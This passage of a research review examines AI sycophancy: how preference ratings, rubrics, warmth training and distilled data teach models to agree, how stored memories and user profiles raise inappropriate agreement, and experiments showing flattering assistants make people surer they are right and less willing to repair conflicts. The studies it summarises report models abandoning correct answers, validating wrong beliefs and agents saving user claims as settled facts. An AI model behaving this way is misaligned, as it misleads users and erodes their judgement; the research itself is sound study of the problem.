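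The exceptions came when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a situation involving other people. In these cases, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was +23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena raters did prefer less agreeable answers when a user was wrong but had signalled that they welcomed criticism. The collections differ in both their questions and their raters, so it is hard to say which explains the contrast.

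Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story, and on average they do. But the two-point gap is less reassuring than it looks. It is small mainly because the grader gave both answers the same verdict on inappropriate agreement in four pairs out of five, and a reward model can't learn much about such agreement from those pairs. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. Among the pairs that differ, raters therefore chose inappropriate agreement about 55% of the time, as in Hanne's example. The figure is about 58% for HH-RLHF and about 50% for Community Alignment.

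The calculation shows that the bias in these ratings, though small, is large enough to matter, but it doesn't mean that a model trained on Chatbot Arena would endorse 65% of errors. The preferred answers may have won for other reasons, such as better writing, and the researchers audited the ratings without training a model on them. The verdicts also depend on the grader. In one comparison, the default grader flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement and another flagged 31%, although all three graders the team tried rated preferred answers as more agreeable on average.

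### Agreement without human raters

Developers can also have a language model rate answers against a written rubric. The Meta team's second study tested whether a rubric for an apparently good quality can reward sycophancy by accident. From about 3,600 values that AI systems express in real conversations, the researchers picked 20 that seemed likely to cause trouble, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked a model to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

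For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. One copy's judge used a rubric that emphasised the value, and the other's used a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases on average, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained to favour the opposites. A model trained under a neutral judge scored 37.89%.

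The difference of about three points went the same way for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at almost six points. It also grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, as expected from the amplification argument. Still, the neutral judge's model was already at nearly 38%, so the rubrics account for little of the total. When the team picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The study shows that a careless rubric can teach a model to agree, but not how often this happens in commercial training. The effect is also smaller than the one the same researchers found when they added a user profile.

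Preference training can produce agreement even when neither a human nor a judge has rewarded it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model with published training data. When they objected to its correct answers to factual questions, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after.

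Much of the preference data consisted of pairs in which a large model had written the "preferred" answer and a very small one the "rejected" answer. The developers assumed that the large model's answers were better, without anyone comparing the two. But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure, and OLMo 3 learned this tendency along with the better writing. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving way reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

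Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found only 11 examples, out of some 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar search using AI judges and measurements of the model's internal activity. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

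### Training a model to be warm

Companies also train assistants to be friendly, which can have a similar effect even without ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

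The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London.

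Any extra training might have had this effect. To test this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

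One reason for caution is that the researchers' training for warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model trained to validate people may well validate their errors too, and different training might produce a warm assistant that still corrects them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on the answers of skilled therapists, who have to be warm while also correcting people. They also acknowledge that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs.

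### Models that agree before anyone rates them

Measuring sycophancy after each stage of training tests the common story more directly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three small open models, testing whether they drop correct answers under pressure, echo the user's opinions and spare the user's feelings when giving advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

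One of the three models was OLMo 3, for which Blank and colleagues found a jump of 20 points. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which it dropped correct answers rose by only about 3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Yang's team used objections that escalated as far as citing sources, and the model dropped correct answers most of the time even before preference training. Blank's team instead averaged over milder and stronger objections, which probably left more room for an increase.

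*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why such studies disagree. It reports tests of 13 versions of models from five families, and distinguishes favouring a claim included in the question from abandoning an answer because the user objects. If a question comes with a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", even models fresh from pre-training lean towards B, and they lean further if the claim comes from a professor, which is a reasonable habit to pick up from human writing. Models fresh from pre-training rarely abandon an answer because the user objects, but every version with later training does so more often. When the user's objection named another answer, most of these later versions gave up answers they had been confident in about as readily as ones they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance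 than like weighing evidence.

Human approval could still be involved indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. A small model may learn to agree by imitating a larger one that learned it from people's ratings. Commercial developers don't publish their models at each stage of training, so outsiders can't check this.

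### How much of the common story survives

Ratings can make a model more sycophantic, and probably did in April 2025. Two of the three collections have a small but real bias towards inappropriate agreement, which hard enough training could amplify. But the claim that ratings are the main source of sycophancy is weak, because models can also learn to agree from the text and examples they imitate, a badly worded rubric or another model's behaviour. Raters also often preferred agreement because it was deserved, so their choices can't all be explained by a liking for flattery.

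This puts more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples, write the rubrics and decide how much weight a thumbs-up gets. A company that stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would remove one source of pressure towards agreement, but its assistant might still flatter users. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that collecting ratings differently could help, though nobody has yet tested this by training one model on each set of ratings and comparing the results.

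## Does knowing the user make an assistant more sycophantic?

Training can leave a model inclined to agree with everyone. Most experiments that compared a model's answers with and without information about the user found more sycophancy when the model had that information. The increase ranged from nothing measurable to more than 50 percentage points. However, when people asked for personal advice, the personalised answers were in one respect more independent.

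### Measuring agreement with and without an answer key

To test for sycophancy on questions with a right answer, researchers first check that the model answers correctly with no information about the user. They then add a record of the user asserting something false and ask again. If the model switches to the answer that fits the user's mistake, they count it as sycophancy. They don't count a switch to some other wrong answer, because the extra text has caused an error without making the model agree with the user.

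Requests for personal advice have no correct answers to score replies against, so ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng and colleagues, uses verdicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". People there describe a conflict, and other members judge who was in the wrong. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the test uses disputes in which the forum blamed the person who posted. One model gives its opinion, and a second model checks whether the reply suggests that the poster did anything wrong. If not, the reply counts as sycophantic. In 42% of cases, models approved of behaviour that the forum had condemned.

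Suppose Hanne cancels dinner with a friend an hour beforehand and asks whether she was wrong. The test counts "You have every right to protect your evenings" as sycophantic, but not if the reply adds that an earlier message would have been kinder, so it misses a lot of milder flattery. It also relies on the judgment of a crowd of strangers who have heard only one side of the story. Their verdict is a reasonable stand-in for what a candid friend might say, but less reliable than the answer to a chemistry question.

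### Real chats and stored profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 students at US colleges for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions for two weeks. They made 90 requests each on average, on subjects from coursework to romantic films.

The researchers then picked ten disputes that the Reddit forum had decided against the poster and had ChatGPT rewrite them as questions any student might ask. Five models gave advice on each dispute under four conditions: with no context, with a student's whole chat history, with a memory profile condensed from that history, and with unrelated chats of the same length that contained nothing about any user.

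| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

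The paper gives these changes as percentages, such as "+45%" for Gemini, but they are differences in percentage points. They come from a linear regression in which each answer scores 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't, so a coefficient of 0.45 means Gemini went from 30% to roughly 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%. The 75% is approximate because the coefficient strictly describes users who were neither men nor liberals, though neither characteristic made a significant difference.

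Some of the increase does not come from knowing the user. The unrelated chats raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. That was most of the increase seen with the students' own chats for Gemini, and all of it for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's results are also less reliable, because it produced gibberish when given 38% of the students' histories and the researchers excluded those.

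The memory profiles had larger effects than the raw chats in three of the five models, but only the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. A model told to use a profile may respond as if it had been asked to be supportive.

GPT 5.1 is the important exception. It showed some sycophancy from the start, finding no fault in 41% of cases. That rate had plenty of room to rise or fall, but neither the chats nor the profiles changed it significantly. Ashia Wilson, one of the researchers, told MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems that the effect of personalisation "really depends on the context itself" (MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*).

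The same students also rated how closely short explanations of US political topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding a student's chats made no significant difference on average, but it did when the chats had revealed the student's politics. The students also rated how accurately each model had guessed their views. When the guess was very accurate, they rated the explanations closer to their views than when the model made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These shifts are modest, and the ratings don't show whether an explanation had become one-sided or just more relevant to the reader.

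### Does it have to be the right user's profile?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used invented users, whose profiles they could swap, to separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with one particular persona, and labelled the claim in each message beforehand as false, contested or impossible to verify. A grading model then flagged inappropriate agreement, as in their study of ratings.

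The study tested 14 models under 13 conditions. In one, the models had no personal context. In the other 12, they received 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier conversation, along with a one-paragraph profile of the right persona, a profile of another persona or no profile. The conversation came from a persona, a fixed set of science, mathematics and coding questions, or a mixture of the two.

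| What the model received before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The right profile | +6.97 points |
| The right profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 points |
| The right profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A conversation that included a persona's messages, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Another persona's profile | little change |
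| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 points |

The most informative control is the swapped profile, which was as long and as personal as the right one but had almost no effect. The increase in agreement therefore came from a match between the profile and the question. By contrast, a chat with the wrong persona still raised agreement a little, perhaps because the model keeps up the tone of a long, sociable exchange.

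The profile had the largest effect when it came directly before the question. When a long technical conversation came in between, the profile's contribution fell to 3.87 points, measured against the conversation alone, which lowered agreement by 1.45 points. When the conversation was with the same persona, the contribution fell to 1.82 points. The profile may have less effect when it is further from the question, or the conversation may already have contained most of the same information.

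All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often with the right profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94). The user's manner mattered much more. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who sounded defensive or sure of themselves, and with 14.0% of those from users who invited criticism.

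The average increase means about 70 more cases of inappropriate agreement per 1,000 questions of this kind. The total would rise from roughly 216 without a profile to 286 with one, if the three levels of openness in the test are equally common, as its design intends. The profile would add 3 cases with Claude 4.6 Opus and 214 with GPT-4o Mini.

The researchers wrote every test message to suit the persona's profile and to contain a claim that the model shouldn't simply accept. Most of what people ask an assistant contains no such claim. If one question in 50 did (an invented figure), 1,000 ordinary questions would include 20 of them, and the profile would add between one and two sycophantic answers. The researchers think their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, because invented users state their preferences more clearly and consistently than real people do. But each test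 ended after one answer, so the study couldn't detect what happens in a longer conversation, where a user who has just won agreement might press further.

### Warmer answers that don't always give way

A personalised answer can be kinder without being less candid. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured kindness and candour separately in nine models. They generated 500 personas from randomly drawn traits, including age, education, income and personality, and added a persona to half of the prompts. A grading model then compared each personalised answer with the unpersonalised one and chose the one that showed more of a given quality. If personalisation made no difference, the grading model would choose the personalised answer 50% of the time.

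| Quality | Personalised answer showed more of it: personal advice | Personalised answer showed more of it: Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The personalised answers were usually more validating and more hedged. But in personal advice they were much less likely to accept the user's framing, and this held for eight of the nine models. In the Reddit disputes, acceptance of the user's framing didn't change on average, and the personas didn't affect how the models assigned blame. These figures measure how often one answer beat the other, not by how much, so 65.8% could reflect many tiny differences in wording.

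Kelley and Riedl interpret the result on advice as a gain in independence. A model given someone's traits can suggest an explanation for the problem that the person hadn't considered. But the traits were random, so the new explanation may well be worse than the person's own. For example, if an answer attributes Hanne's quarrel with a colleague to her low conscientiousness, it challenges her framing without necessarily improving on it. The grader checked only whether the answer accepted the framing and didn't assess the quality of the alternative.

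In debates, personas had the opposite effect. A model argued for a position, such as that biofuels are sustainable, and the user replied only that they strongly disagreed. In 72.6% of comparisons, the model's next answer was more open to the user's view when the reply came with a persona. A person's age or temperament has no bearing on whether biofuels are sustainable, so the extra openness was unjustified. In a check on one model, Qwen 3, demographic details alone had an effect, but neutral text unrelated to the user did not.

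The researchers propose that models copy roles from human writing, in which advisers diagnose problems and peers in a debate try to avoid conflict. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it directly.

They also ran ten-round arguments between two copies of Qwen 3. Telling the defending copy about its opponent's persona didn't make it abandon its position significantly more often. It gave way more when the opponent built its arguments around personal experiences invented to fit the persona. The same happened when the argument was about a conflict between a user's long-term goal and short-term wish, such as avoiding injury and training to extremes. The personal arguments also differed in content, so the result may be due as much to persuasive anecdotes as to stored information. On factual questions, personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

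### Notes that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Turning a conversation into stored notes can itself cause harm. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three products that developers use to add memory to an assistant. In invented conversations, a user insisted on a mistaken view while the assistant politely corrected it. Each product saved notes as it normally would. A model then answered a related question using either those notes or the entire conversation.

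The table shows how often models that had been right switched to the user's answer in situations with a moral and an immoral option.

| Model | Entire conversation | Zep's notes | MemOS's notes | Mem0's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 15.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 21.0% | 47.9% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 17.3% | 30.6% | 46.7% |
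| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 31.8% | 61.1% | 69.8% |

The largest gap was 53.6 points, for Kimi K2.5 with Mem0, which is more than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine, where sycophancy rates were 1.5% to 5.7% with the entire conversation and at most 14.4% with notes. For MiniMax 2.5, MemOS's notes produced slightly less sycophancy than the conversation did.

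A second comparison suggests the cause was that Mem0's notes kept the user's statements but dropped the assistant's replies. When GPT-5.2 had the entire conversation, it sided with the user 6.1% of the time if the assistant had corrected the user's mistake and 15.5% if the assistant had endorsed it. With Mem0's notes, the rates were 41.0% and 43.7%, so the earlier correction made little difference.

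Hanne's belief about frozen chicken shows how this could happen. She tells her assistant that freezing kills salmonella, the assistant explains that it doesn't, and the software files a note:

```
The user freezes raw chicken to kill salmonella.
```

Months later, she asks how long to cook some chicken from the freezer. The note accurately records what she said, but the model no longer has any record that anyone disagreed with her.

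In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, Zep, whose product was tested in the study, objected to an earlier workshop version. It argues that much of the measured sycophancy was models following instructions, because the prompt told them to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". It adds that Mem0 discards the assistant's messages by design, while Zep keeps both sides of the conversation.

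The revised paper helps check the first point because it reports results on the moral questions for notes and entire conversations, each with both the vendors' prompt and a minimal one. With the same prompt, notes produced 10 to 15 points more sycophancy than the entire conversation. The vendors' prompt added 4 to 9 points, whether the model read notes or the conversation. So the prompt did inflate the results, but using notes had a larger effect. Zep's second point fits the figures better, since its notes increased sycophancy the least on the moral questions, though they still produced more than the entire conversation for all five models.

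The workshop version of *Recalling Too Well* also reported that models with stored notes tailored 87–91% of their creative answers to a preference the user had once mentioned, compared with 47–55% for models given the chat history. Zep replies that, by this measure, a model fails if it recommends a user's favourite dystopian novel when they ask for a dystopian novel. This objection seems fair and makes the creative result hard to interpret.

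### Agents that decide what to remember

Some newer assistants, often called agents, manage their own files and decide what to write down. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each of the 1,600 tasks began with a chat in which a user made a dubious claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes.

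In one task, the user insists that nobody should ever discard belongings and describes a method for keeping everything called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it 68.1% of the time, against 35.6% when it hadn't. These figures average four measures, including whether the claim entered the agent's reasoning, so they cover more than open agreement. The gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so any tendency for agents to save claims they already find convincing can't be the main explanation.

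The agents also changed claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of annotated runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact about the user's life. In 25% of runs, they omitted that the claim came from the user. Wording strongly affected what the agents saved. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims that the user phrased as opinions and 74% of the same claims phrased as signed notes.

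Newer models failed much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. The newest models in four families challenged users more often and saved fewer claims. But they failed 40.8% of the time when they had saved a claim and 16.8% when they hadn't, a larger ratio than for the models they replaced.

### A test built to find the worst cases

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of memories about a user, followed by a question that called for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 97% of the 200 sycophancy cases, and three models failed on all of them.

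The researchers used software to search for those cases. One model invented combinations of memories and questions, three others answered, and a judge scored how badly the memories had distorted the answers. The software kept the combinations that distorted the answers and varied them to find worse ones. The researchers then tried the most effective combinations on three further models, added harmless memories as padding and had people check that each case was realistic. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

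The scoring was strict too. Each model answered three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of the time and its three answers are independent, it fails the case with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed on 36% of single answers. The formula would give 74% from that rate, but the actual figure was 59% because the same cases tended to go wrong repeatedly. For the median model, the single-answer failure rate works out at about 87%, lower than 97% but still very high.

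Two controls show that the memories caused most of these failures. When the researchers removed the memories for five models, the average failure rate fell to about 30%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since the judge could still see the memories and may have mistaken coincidence for agreement. When the researchers gave models the memories from a different case, failure rates on a sample of 50 fell from 59–100% to 6–42%.

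PersistBench also has 200 cases that test whether a model brings in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life, as ChatGPT did with Willison's costumed dog. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen 3. Failures were most common when the memories were about education or formative experiences and the question was about health.

Another 100 cases require the memories for a good answer, and the median failure rate on these was 16.5%. A model's skill at using memories was a poor predictor of its skill at ignoring them. Gemini 3 Pro failed on only 4% of the cases that needed memory but on every sycophancy case. GPT-4o failed on fewer of the sycophancy cases, 88%, but also on more than half of the cases that needed memory.

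### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in what the memory contains. In *Recalling Too Well*, PersistBench and the study of agents, the model received a belief that bore directly on the next question or was likely to distort the answer, and the effects were large. The Meta team's profiles described a person the question suited, and the average effect was moderate. Kelley and Riedl's random traits had no bearing on who was to blame in a Reddit dispute, and they didn't change the verdicts.

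Jain and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. Their students' profiles were unrelated to the ten disputes, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45 points more sycophantic. The Meta study also tested that model, but no model's increase exceeded 21.4 points, even with a closely matched profile. One likely reason for the difference is the instruction to personalise. Another is that the disputes ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", which invites reassurance in a way that a factual claim does not. Nobody has yet run the two designs side by side with the same models.

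The form of the memory also matters, and the studies agree fairly well on this. Condensed notes or profiles did more harm than the conversations they came from in three of the five models Jain and colleagues tested, and in nearly every comparison in *Recalling Too Well*. The Meta team's short profiles also did more harm, on average, than long conversations. A summary puts the user's views in a few prominent lines and leaves out the exchanges that qualified them. This is a problem for companies, because condensing is what lets an assistant remember months of chats.

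A model's susceptibility varies from test to test. GPT-5.1 didn't react to the students' profiles, but with Mem0's notes, its successor GPT-5.2 became much more sycophantic on moral questions (from 6.1% to 41.0%) and only slightly more on scientific ones (from 1.5% to 4.3%). A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next. Most of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and the sharp improvement in GPT-6-Sol suggests that older figures may overstate the problem in the newest products.

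Grading errors add some noise to these results. *Recalling Too Well* used multiple-choice questions for its main results, so it didn't need a judge to decide whether the assistant had agreed with the user. The other studies used language models as judges. These matched human verdicts in about 92% of cases in the Meta team's study, 81.5% in Jain and colleagues' study and 78% of PersistBench's sycophancy cases. Errors of that size could hide a difference of a few points, but they are unlikely to produce one of 30 or 40, provided the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the memories.

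Only Jain and colleagues used real people's chats, but they took the disputes from Reddit, not from the students' own lives. They also built their own memory profiles, because companies don't let outsiders experiment on their products' memory. They suggest testing assistants within people's own conversations and asking those people to judge the answers. That would come closer to measuring how often Hanne gets agreement when she needs an objection.

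## How do personalised and agreeable assistants affect their users?

To learn how assistants affect people, researchers have to give people different assistants and compare the people afterwards, because scoring a model's answers doesn't measure their effects on users. In such experiments, flattering assistants made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it, yet people still preferred the flattering assistants. Giving an assistant a memory of its user had smaller effects, and on most measures researchers detected none. Talking to an assistant every day may itself change people, and this is easy to mistake for an effect of flattery or memory.

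### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", then read a reply that either defended or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a version that sided with them or one that didn't.

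Afterwards, all participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the effect of flattering replies on the average ratings, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
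| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or to an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. Even so, people rated their belief that they were right at about 5.2 on average after a flattering conversation and 4.2 after a critical one. People in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. This comparison was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating.

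A warm tone made no difference to people's judgements, so the effect seems to have come from the approval itself. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the assistant's instructions for the live conversations. The flattering version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compares constant approval with constant disapproval, and some of the difference in results may come from the disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody judged who had been at fault in the real conflicts,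 so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng and Lee, built a neutral assistant for comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had a model remove affirming language from the assistant's replies. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering assistant didn't make people blame the other party more, or make them worse at seeing the other side, than one with the neutral assistant. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from thinking yourself right, but it suggests that flattery has a weaker effect when compared with neutrality than with criticism.

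### People reward flattery

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the flattering assistant again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. Some described it as "objective" or "honest", although it had taken their side. People who saw it as objective were also more easily swayed.

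Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. They included a neutral assistant because almost any assistant might look good beside one that always disapproves. The flattering assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

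The choice experiment provides stronger evidence of a preference for flattery than the rating datasets used in training, where agreement won only slightly more often than correction. One likely reason is that participants were judging answers about their own lives, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. Each conversation in the experiment lasted only three exchanges, but the ratings that companies collect are often quick reactions too.

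The result also suggests that OpenAI's plan to let users choose among personalities would be a weak safeguard against flattery.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The software wiped the chat history after each conversation, so any effect came from the assistant's manner and repeated use, not from its memory of earlier conversations.

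By the end of the study, people with the flattering assistant were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, with an average rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them. Flattery didn't reduce their willingness to admit they might be wrong, and their general mood was no better or worse than in the other groups.

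A shorter experiment by the same team suggests a possible reason for the drop in satisfaction. After one conversation with a flattering assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. For example, if an assistant agrees with everything Hanne says about a quarrel at work, it may feel like hard work when her sister asks whether she might have been short with her colleague, even though that question is more useful than the assistant's agreement.

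The difference in satisfaction is only a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure. It is also unclear whether the flattering assistant made people less satisfied with others or the neutral one made them more so. Satisfaction was measured in surveys between the start and end of the study, which people without an assistant didn't fill in. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. That is true if the effect lasts, but nobody has followed people for longer than a few weeks.

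### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation directly. They all work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalised assistant, so their employer had an interest in the findings. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which left them less room to pick convenient results.

The study covers 992 people who discussed their relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They talked about matters such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. Chance put each person in one of three groups:

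- In the control group, the assistant knew nothing about the user and kept nothing from one day to the next.
- In the memory group, it received a summary of the earlier conversations, which a model updated after each day.
- In the survey group, it had a profile from the start, based on a long questionnaire about the user's personality, life events, politics, hobbies and goals.

People rated both personalised assistants as much better informed about them. But personalisation did not significantly affect how close they felt to the assistant, how intimate they found the conversations, how comfortable they felt asking a chatbot for advice or how much they regretted sharing information.

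To test for over-reliance, the researchers had the assistant suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did.

These results rule out large effects better than small ones. The average closeness rating was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a modest effect, but ended up with about 330.

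In the exploratory analyses, however, the memory group accepted more plausible suggestions than the control group, by about half a suggestion on average. Accepting a plausible suggestion is not a mistake, so this may reflect greater openness to the assistant's ideas rather than over-reliance.

People in the memory group may also have revealed more about themselves than they realised. The researchers used software to count personal details in users' messages. The count rose from day to day in every group, but about 60% faster in the memory group than in the control group. It averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group over the five days, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, surveys that ask people how much they disclose will not detect it.

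After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the assistant's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an assistant seems to know them too soon, but this can't explain the result for the memory group, whose assistant had no memories yet. Both personalised assistants already had instructions to tailor their answers and avoid generic ones, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may be responsible. By the fifth day, the gap between the survey group and the control group had roughly halved.

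The researchers did not correct most of the exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made. In 30 such comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. The chart caption suggests that the survey profile may increase regret and that memory makes the assistant seem less creepy, but the tests in the text found no significant difference in either.

By the end of the study, the memory group was less inclined than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice or care from a chatbot. This result is exploratory, but it is evidence against the worry that memory draws people in. The survey group was also less accepting of chatbot advice. Perhaps personalised answers reminded people that they were talking to software that stored information about them, but the study didn't test this.

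### Warmth had more effect than memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that varied both an assistant's manner and its memory. For four weeks, about 2,000 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers changed the model's manner by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. At one extreme the model joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the relationship, while at the other it was cold and formal.

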